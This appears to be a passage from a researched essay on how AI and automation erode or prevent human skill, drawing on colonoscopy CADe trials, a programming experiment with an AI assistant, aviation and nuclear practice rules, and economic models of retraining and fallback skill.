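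To test learning, the researchers would have had to randomly assign the trainees instead of the patients. One group would learn with CADe and the other without, and then both would work unaided. By the usual formula, detecting a shortfall of 10 percentage points from an unaided ADR of 44.5 per cent takes at least 370 unaided examinations per group. The total of at least 740 is close to the size of Lau and colleagues' trial.

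The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial stopped using CADe, but they had learned a good deal without it before the trial began.

### Fifty-two programmers and a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on learning with AI among 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there, so a commercial motive would have favoured the opposite of what they found.

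Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution on request. The researchers told participants to finish two tasks as fast as they could, within 35 minutes. Then everyone took a quiz without AI. It covered Trio's concepts, code reading and debugging.

Scientific American reports that the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations (p = .010), which puts the average AI user below about 77 per cent of the people who worked without AI. With 26 people in each group, the true gap could be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 per cent, not the 17 per cent it states, but the error hardly affects the conclusion.

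The AI users learned less and got little benefit in return. They were not significantly faster, although all of them finished and four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The groups differed most on the questions about finding errors, the skill a person needs to check an AI's code. Shen and Tamkin think people learned this skill by getting stuck. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them, while the typical AI user encountered one.

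The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups by how they used the assistant.

| What the person did with the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
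| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33 per cent. The 12 in the last three averaged 69 per cent, about the same as people without AI, though the 86 per cent in those rows comes from two people. Participants chose how to use the AI, so these scores don't show that thoughtful use does no harm, although that may be true. Those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers, in which case they might have scored well above 69 per cent without AI.

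Another comparison suggests that typing out code is not enough to learn from it. AI users who retyped the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it in and did no better on the quiz.

Participants in the AI group also rated their own learning lower, and some commented that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. This is mild evidence against Macnamara and colleagues' fear that AI users don't notice what they are missing. However, participants filled in the survey after the quiz, so they may have noticed their gaps because of the quiz.

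### What carries over to clinicians

Like these programmers, a junior doctor who asks a language model for a diagnosis receives a finished answer and can decide whether to ask why it is right. Tsim and colleagues mention a second-year resident who struggled to explain the reasoning behind an AI-written note that was flawless in structure and detail. The experiment gives good reason to expect that some trainees will finish their work with AI without learning from it.

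The experiment with programmers can't establish how much learning trainee doctors would lose. It lasted about an hour, whereas doctors train for years. The programmers had no reason to remember Trio afterwards, but trainee doctors have to pass examinations and answer to supervisors. The programmers were also experienced people learning one new tool, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Somebody new to the whole field might not know enough to ask a useful question.

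The result applies less well to CADe, which never gives a complete answer. Searching a bowel is also a visual skill that people develop over hundreds of examinations, and a written quiz doesn't measure it.

Another difference between programming and endoscopy favours AI, because endoscopy trainees who work without it get plenty of practice at searching but very little feedback on what they miss. A programmer's mistake often stops the program with an error message, and much of what the unaided group learned seems to have come from those messages. An endoscopist who overlooks a polyp gets no such signal. Supervisors in the Hong Kong trial were supposed to record any polyp that a trainee passed by, but they recorded only two in 766 examinations. Lau and colleagues cite earlier research which found that doctors miss up to 26 per cent of adenomas, so the trainees almost certainly missed many more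 than two polyps and never found out.

### Whether AI could be the teacher

CADe could supply that feedback without a human supervisor's fatigue or absences. It can mark a polyp just as the trainee passes it, when the correction is most useful. Some clinicians have similar hopes for software that interprets heart tracings. In the interview study *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, some feared for juniors who were "born into that system", while others thought software that highlights the relevant part of a tracing could help students learn to read one.

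For this to work in colonoscopy, several things would probably have to be true:

1. The trainee searches first. If the mark appears as soon as the polyp comes into view, the trainee never learns whether they would have seen it. The software could wait a few seconds, or the trainee could go through a recording afterwards.
2. The trainee finds out whether the mark was right. Those in Hong Kong reported about one false mark per colonoscopy.
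3. Somebody explains the miss. The trainee may have moved too fast or not known what a flat polyp looks like, and a box on the screen doesn't distinguish between these.
4. Someone else teaches what the software can't, such as how to look behind folds. A trainee who learned only from its marks would also inherit whatever it tends to miss.
5. The help tapers off. Education researchers have found that guidance which helps a beginner can become useless or distracting once the learner knows the subject, and only unaided work shows whether the skill is there.

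Ordinary CADe meets few of these conditions because its makers designed it to find polyps during an examination, not to teach. The Japanese results are not encouraging either, since the weaker detectors, who had the most to learn, did not improve.

It would also be unwise to rely on trainees to use AI well of their own accord. Half the programmers did not, and they were experienced volunteers. Beginners are often poor judges of what they know. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students working with simulated patients, in which at least 95 per cent overestimated their performance. A student who feels sure of the material has little reason to ask the AI to explain it. The case for AI as a teacher therefore supports software that makes the trainee look or think first, and gives little support to leaving the usual tool switched on.

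### Where future overseers would come from

Bainbridge's concern about plants that relied on skills learned by hand also applies to hospitals, because most of the people checking medical AI learned their work without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes the skill people already have from the formation of new skill. Records of how people use AI can show them applying existing skill without showing whether they are forming new skill.

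In a survey that Tsim and colleagues cite, 85.5 per cent of doctors in postgraduate training already used AI for clinical decisions, academic writing or research, and 97.1 per cent reported no formal instruction in it. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) warns that a generation of doctors could be less prepared to work without AI if trainees no longer struggle with difficult cases.

Never-skilling could also pass from one generation of clinicians to the next. Trainees need a supervisor who can see what they and the software have both missed. If supervisors learned with CADe always on and never acquired that ability, they can't teach it. More practice with the AI off would then not help trainees much, because nobody in the room could point out their errors.

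A hospital might be slow to notice. Suppose that doctors who trained without AI find 75 per cent of lesions unaided, those who train with it find only 50 per cent, careers last 30 years and the same number of doctors joins each year. These figures are invented, and the true gap could be zero. After t years, up to 30, the average for the whole staff would be

75 − 25 × (t ÷ 30) per cent

which falls by less than one percentage point a year. After ten years the average would still be about 67 per cent, and a third of the doctors who could have taught the skill would have retired. A hospital that tested its newly qualified doctors separately, with the AI off, could see the whole 25-point gap in the first year.

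## Whether practice preserves the skill, and what it costs

Testing people with the automation off can reveal that a skill is missing, but testing alone does not preserve it. Researchers have suggested more unaided practice, simulator training and closer monitoring of the automation. Airlines have used versions of all three for years, yet there is little direct evidence that any of them stops experienced people's skills from fading. Each also has drawbacks, and an employer who weighs them may decide to let some of the skill fade.

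### More practice with the automation off

Most of the evidence for unaided practice comes from comparing pilots who happened to get different amounts of it, as Haslbeck and Hoermann did with short-haul and long-haul pilots. Casner and colleagues found no significant link between recent practice and performance on the arrival or the approach, but so few of their Boeing 747 pilots practised on raw data that this is only weak evidence against a link.

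Casner and colleagues still recommend more raw-data flying. They think that following the flight director's commands by hand, as most of the pilots did when they practised, probably isn't enough to keep instrument scanning sharp. They suggest practising navigation and diagnosis more often, in flight or in regular training. They also warn that their reassuring results on hand flying may no longer hold if airlines cut back early training in it.

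Nobody knows how much practice is enough, and the few relevant results are discouraging. In the flight-planning experiment, students who alternated between the slide rule and its automated version lost almost as much accuracy as those who used only the automated version between tests. The Polish endoscopists did nearly half of the analysed examinations without AI, and their unaided detection still fell. If AI caused that fall, switching it off in one examination in ten would probably not have prevented it. The Japanese doctors also worked without AI about half the time, and their performance did not decline, but their results don't show that working without it a tenth of the time would have been enough.

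The quality of practice may matter more than the amount. Practice with feedback on missed polyps might preserve more skill with fewer examinations, but none of these studies tested that.

### Simulator training

Simulators let people rehearse rare failures without putting anyone at risk. Casner and colleagues cite research suggesting that even computer-based simulators might maintain the cognitive skills of flying. In medicine, Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. That result is about learning skills and may not apply to keeping them.

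In the 747 study, the seven pilots who reported practising puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training handled the failures no better than the other nine. This is a reason to doubt that such practice helps, but the groups were far too small to rule out a benefit. Nine of the 16 pilots diagnosed the faulty heading indicator. Even if six of those nine had been among the seven who practised, giving success rates of 86 per cent with practice and 33 per cent without, an exact test would have given a p-value of about .06, just short of significance.

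A better reason for doubt is that airline training may be too predictable. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a 2013 NASA study that tested pilots on abnormal events, both scripted as airlines often do and with less warning. The responses pilots had practised did not seem to carry over well to realistic conditions. NASA's *Human Factors of Automation in the Airline Cockpit*, a slide deck from about 2014, adds that airlines use a single example to train pilots for each kind of abnormal event.

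The 2013 study recommended turning the automation off in training, so that pilots learn to identify problems without its alerts. Airlines do not always do this. A pilot authorised to conduct evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that during evaluations most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the chance of an error that counts against them. One airline encouraged crews to use full automation in the simulator, but Airbus devoted the first simulator session for its A350 to manual flying.

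### Watching the automation more closely

Casner and colleagues suggest closer monitoring, which seems to be the remedy that needs the fewest extra resources because pilots already sit in front of the instruments. But they question whether people can get better at monitoring at all. According to the NASA slides, the problem had attracted a lot of attention but no solutions, and airlines did little to train pilots in monitoring.

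Accident records show why regulators want better monitoring. The auditors cite a 1994 study by American accident investigators that identified monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents. This suggests that poor monitoring is dangerous, but it isn't evidence that training improves monitoring.

Pilots commonly announce every change in the automation's mode. Airbus and Boeing both recommend this technique, but ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, says research on its effectiveness is mixed. It should help only if pilots think about the words rather than just reciting them. In the 747 study, four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

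Regulators would also need a way to tell whether monitoring had improved. FAA inspectors told auditors from the Office of Inspector General they did not know how to assess it beyond listening for such announcements. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed mentioned monitoring. The auditors point to more direct measures, such as whether a pilot detects a changed autopilot setting. They recommended that the FAA develop measures for airlines to use, but the FAA agreed only to define pilots' monitoring duties.

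Turning off some of the automation may be a more reliable way to get pilots to follow the flight, since the 747 pilots' minds wandered much less when they flew or navigated manually. Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that designers could use less automation to keep the operator's workload at a suitable level. According to the NASA slides, no one in aviation had explored this idea.

### What aviation regulators did

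The FAA's safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (January 2013) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. It cited an increase in manual handling errors and warned that continuous use of the autopilot could weaken a pilot's ability to recover the aircraft quickly. It suggested practice when the workload was low. That September, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint body of government and industry, completed a report on the subject. One of its 18 recommendations was that the FAA develop standards and guidance for maintaining manual skills, including opportunities to practise them.

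Three years later, the auditors found that the FAA could not tell whether the alert had worked. Senior officials estimated that airlines used automation 90 per cent of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot in daily flying. Two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these restricted it to "low-threat" environments, and its managers admitted that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them.

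Asking pilots how much they practise is not a good substitute for flight records. The pilots in Gillen's study fell below the licence standard as a group, although 80 per cent of them said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. They may have exaggerated their practice, or it may not have been demanding enough to maintain the skill, and flight records could help determine which.

The FAA renewed its advice in 2017, urging airlines to use basic risk-management principles to choose the best times for manual flying (Werfelman, *Maintaining Manual Skills*, 2017). It listed the 747 study among the related guidance. The FAA's longer circular, *Flightpath Management* (2022), which the agency lists as active, also covers how pilots should monitor the aircraft.

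US rules require airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. A 2013 rule also gave airlines until 2019 to add simulator training in manually flown arrivals and departures, stall recovery, and flying without reliable airspeed readings. The last exercise simulates a failure similar to the one that gave the 747 pilots so much trouble.

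The landing rule is a weak safeguard for manual skill. The long-haul first officers in the Airbus research averaged about seven landings in 90 days, more than twice the American minimum, yet long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul ones. Counting landings also doesn't measure whether a pilot can navigate without the computer or diagnose a failed instrument.

European regulators are more cautious than the FAA about practice with passengers on board. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) revised its advice in June 2025. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages manual flying in training and, where feasible, on ordinary flights. But it says airlines should carefully assess when pilots can practise on commercial flights, and contrasts this with the FAA's suggestion of extensive manual flying. European airlines' policies range from using full automation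 except during take-off and landing to switching it off whenever possible below a certain height.

EASA's caution makes sense if pilots fly less precisely by hand, as the 747 pilots appeared to do on their arrivals. EASA advises airlines to use flight data to track such deviations and adjust their policies accordingly. All of this advice is voluntary, and EASA says the safety concern does not currently justify a binding directive.

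### How nuclear plants count practice

American nuclear regulators set a larger minimum. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Every operator also takes an operating test and practises specified abnormal events each year, on a simulator where necessary.

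The shift requirement is 56 or 60 hours a quarter, about 11 per cent of full-time work. Operators on regular shifts would meet it easily, so it presumably matters most for licence holders who have moved to other duties. It also counts hours in the role, and in an automated plant operators may spend most of those hours watching. An airline pilot who monitored a working autopilot for 60 hours would meet a similar rule without practising manual flight.

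The yearly tests and rehearsed emergencies therefore address the effects of automation more directly than the shift count does. The supervised return is also useful because it gives someone who has fallen out of practice a way to resume work. Gan and Gan suggest that organisations could adopt all three elements for people who check automated work, with a minimum based on the number of errors they need to catch rather than on hours. They give no evidence on how well the reactor rules preserve skill.

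### What medicine proposes

Aviation and nuclear power have rules on practice to preserve skills, but medicine has only proposals. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend separate audits and AI-off practice, which is planned work or simulation with the AI disabled. Levartovsky and Kopylov propose periodic AI-off sessions for trainees, structured tests of competence, and teaching on early cancers and on serrated polyps, a flatter kind that is easy to miss. They reported in December 2025 that professional bodies, including the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, were developing guidance for training with AI but had little evidence to base it on.

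Separate audits would work better for departments than for individual doctors. Suppose a doctor does 500 colonoscopies a year, 50 of them unaided. At the old Polish detection rate of 28.4 per cent, chance would typically move the year's unaided ADR by

√(0.284 × 0.716 ÷ 50) = 0.064

or about six percentage points either way, which is as large as the whole Polish decline. For a department of 20 such doctors, the figure falls to about 1.4 points. A hospital could therefore notice that its doctors as a group were getting worse, but would need a test on video clips to find out which of them needed help.

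Other organisations restrict AI before people start to depend on it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) lists measures such as requiring a minimum number of cases without AI before granting access, and requiring workers to commit to a judgement before consulting it. Shell, for instance, requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before using AI. These measures seem best suited to preventing never-skilling, and would do less for an experienced doctor who met the minimum years ago.

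Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 will require organisations using those systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But as Gan and Gan point out, the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should check their competence for periods when the AI is unavailable.

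These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products such as medical devices, so it probably applies to CADe.

### What AI-off practice costs patients

When a doctor practises with the AI off, the patient goes without its help. If AI adds b percentage points to ADR and a hospital switches it off in a share f of examinations, the number of patients per 100 in whom an adenoma goes unfound as a result is

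f × b

Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, switching AI off in one examination in ten would mean about 0.8 fewer detections per 100 patients, all among the ten examined without it.

That figure may be too high if, as the Polish researchers suspect, exposure to AI lowered the unaided results in the trials. They also note that many observational studies found no improvement in ADR. If AI doesn't help at a hospital, its patients lose nothing when doctors practise without it.

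A study of American veterans' hospitals largely avoids the problem the Polish researchers describe, because the comparison sites did not use CADe. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, 42 facilities chosen at random received CADe and 97 did not. ADR rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at the facilities with CADe and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at the others, a difference of 4.9 points. The study measured the effect of having the software available, so the benefit when doctors used it may have been somewhat larger.

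| Source of the estimate | Points AI adds to ADR | Detections forgone per 100 patients, with AI off in one examination in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled trials | 8.1 | 0.81 |
| Veterans' hospitals | 4.9 | 0.49 |
| Polish clinics, aided against unaided in the same winter | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| Pooled trials, if the unaided groups had lost 6 points | 2.1 | 0.21 |

The veterans' network performs about 240,000 colonoscopies a year and has decided to buy CADe for all its facilities. If working without AI lowers the detection rate by 4.9 percentage points, practising that way in a tenth of those examinations would leave adenomas unfound in nearly 1,200 patients a year. The number of extra cancers would be much lower, because many of the growths would be small and doctors might find some at a later examination.

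Practice can repay this cost in two ways. Doctors who keep their skill may find more when the AI is unavailable, and they may also catch more of its errors while it is running. Suppose first that skill matters only when the AI is unavailable, and that practice in a tenth of the other examinations completely prevents a six-point fall in unaided ADR. If the AI is unavailable in a share o of examinations, the hospital breaks even when

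o × 6.0 = (1 − o) × 0.81

which gives an o of about 12 per cent. With the benefit from the veterans' hospitals, the figure is about 8 per cent. Few hospitals would keep software that failed that often, so readiness for breakdowns alone is a weak reason to practise on patients this much.

The case for practice is stronger if unaided skill helps doctors oversee the AI. Even if the software never failed, practising without it in one examination in ten would make up for the lost detection if it kept detection in the other nine 0.9 points higher than it would otherwise be (0.81 ÷ 0.9). A difference that small is quite plausible, but nobody has measured how much a doctor's unaided skill adds to detection with the AI on, so a hospital can't yet tell whether the benefit would outweigh the loss.

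Doctors can practice in ways that reduce the risk of missing polyps in patients. Practicing on video clips takes staff time but causes no missed polyps, although it doesn't exercise the skill of steering the camera. A hospital could also run the software on a screen that only a nurse can see, and have the nurse point out any missed polyp before the endoscopist moves on. The patient would keep most of the benefit of AI, and the doctor would get immediate feedback. However, a doctor who knows the nurse will speak up may search less carefully, as people expecting computer prompts did in the 2020 breast-screening experiment.

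### Why a better checker can leave weaker staff

Gan and Gan studied the same trade-off with a mathematical model. In the model, an organisation uses both an automated checker and staff to look for errors. Staff lose some expertise in every period and regain it through practice and training, both of which cost money. The organisation chooses how much of each to pay for to minimise the total cost of practice, training and missed errors.

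With the values used in their illustration, the share of errors that staff and checker together detect is

Φ(√(0.25 + K + C) − 1.645)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. K is the staff's expertise, and C is the checker's contribution, which drops to zero when the checker fails. The 0.25 represents what people could detect without specialist training, and the 1.645 keeps false alarms at 5 per cent.

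The formula has diminishing returns. Suppose K is 0.48. With the weakest checker in the illustration (C = 2.25), adding one unit of expertise raises detection from 53 to 64 per cent. With the strongest (C = 16), it raises detection from 99.3 to 99.5 per cent. The training costs the same but prevents far fewer errors with the strongest checker, so the organisation buys less of it. During a breakdown, the same unit would still raise detection from 21 to 37 per cent, but breakdowns are less common than normal running.

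The table gives the result after the checker has worked for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and bear the full harm from every missed error. Over the long run, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the one with the weakest. The organisation with the strongest checker is weak mainly at the start of a breakdown, and it begins to recover as soon as staff start retraining.

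That may be a good trade-off when errors are independent and moderately harmful, but it is a poor one when a single missed error could be catastrophic or when someone could choose to act during a breakdown. An organisation facing either risk might instead set a minimum level of expertise. Requiring enough expertise to catch at least half of errors during any breakdown does not increase costs with the two weaker checkers, and increases them by about 15 per cent with the strongest.

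Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from any workplace. In their model, staff lose 15 per cent of their expertise per period, the checker is down 20 per cent of the time, and a period has no fixed length. The model assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed and that errors are equally common whether or not it is working. It also assumes that staff make full use of their own judgement alongside the checker, which would not hold if they had automation bias.

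The main result also depends on human skill and the checker being substitutes. Gan and Gan prove that they are for false-alarm rates above about 2.3 per cent. At lower rates, a better checker can sometimes make expertise more valuable. The formula also treats the staff and the checker as independent sources of evidence, which is doubtful in colonoscopy.

### Why retraining comes too late

An organisation might plan to retrain its staff once the checker fails. Gan and Gan show with simple arithmetic why this is not enough. Suppose the job requires an expertise of 1, staff lose 10 per cent of what they have each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. Staff who start at exactly 1 fall to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the training helps. To be good enough throughout, they must start at

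1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

and then decline through 1.235 and 1.111 to 1.000. More generally, the starting level is the required level divided by qᴸ⁻¹, where q is the share of expertise that survives each period and L is the number of periods before training takes effect.

The 37 per cent surplus is again illustrative. It assumes that no one is already in training and that doing the work by hand during the breakdown does not maintain skill. Endoscopists would get plenty of unaided practice if their software failed, so they might need a much smaller surplus. Pilots whose flight management computer fails have no time to retrain and must rely on the skill they already have.

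### Who gets the practice

Singh and colleagues ask whose skills an employer would choose to maintain through practice. In their two-period model, a firm decides how much work to give people who are less productive than its AI. Involving them lowers output now but builds skill for later. The model separates the AI's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works).

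If workers cannot change jobs, the firm values their skill only as a fallback. It gives the most practice to the least skilled, who have the most room to improve. If workers can leave, firms also compete by offering jobs that build skill. Extra skill is worth most in the labour market to people who already have a lot of it, so practice can shift towards them. In a hospital, senior doctors could get practice that trainees need more.

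More reliable AI reduces the need for a fallback, but workers in the model learn best alongside AI that usually works and occasionally fails. A firm may therefore involve them most when reliability is intermediate. Bainbridge made a similar point, that frequent alarms at least gave operators some practice.

The model also suggests why employers might provide too little practice if none is required. A hospital that pays for a doctor's AI-off practice may lose the doctor to another hospital, which then benefits from it. Singh and colleagues find that when workers give little thought to how much skill a job builds, firms invest less in skill than they would if workers could not leave. Requiring a minimum amount of practice at every hospital would reduce this problem, because none could save money by relying on doctors whom others had kept in practice.

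The two models differ on when a person's skill matters. In the model by Singh and colleagues, it matters to production mainly when the AI fails. Gan and Gan assume that it also helps while the checker is working, and their main result depends on this assumption. If skill helped only during breakdowns, a more accurate checker would not in itself make it less valuable.

### Relying on a second automated check

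An organisation could also protect itself with a backup machine. Gan and Gan accept that if the backup provides enough information when the first checker fails, staff may need little or no expertise in reserve. By their formula, a backup as good as the weakest checker would raise the most exposed organisation's detection rate at the start of a breakdown from 21.5 to about 53 per cent. A backup as good as the intermediate checker would raise it to about 84 per cent, which is higher than any of the three groups of staff achieves alone.

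The backup helps only if it does not fail at the same time as the first checker. Two CADe systems from different makers might miss different polyps, but neither could detect one behind a fold that the endoscopist had not opened up, and a power cut could stop both. If the makers trained them on similar images, both might also miss an unusual growth. An organisation with a good backup would have even less reason to keep its staff in practice, which would leave it more exposed if both systems failed.

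Staff can also compensate for weaker skill by being more suspicious. In the illustration, accepting a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent instead of 5 raises detection at the start of a breakdown from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent without any training. In colonoscopy, doctors would remove more growths that turn out to be harmless, which would add some time and risk for patients. Greater suspicion would not help with polyps the doctor never notices.

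When an automated system fails, sometimes the safest response is to wait until it is working again. A hospital can postpone a routine colonoscopy for a few days if its software goes down, but a crew that loses its flight management computer over the ocean still has to navigate and land the aircraft.
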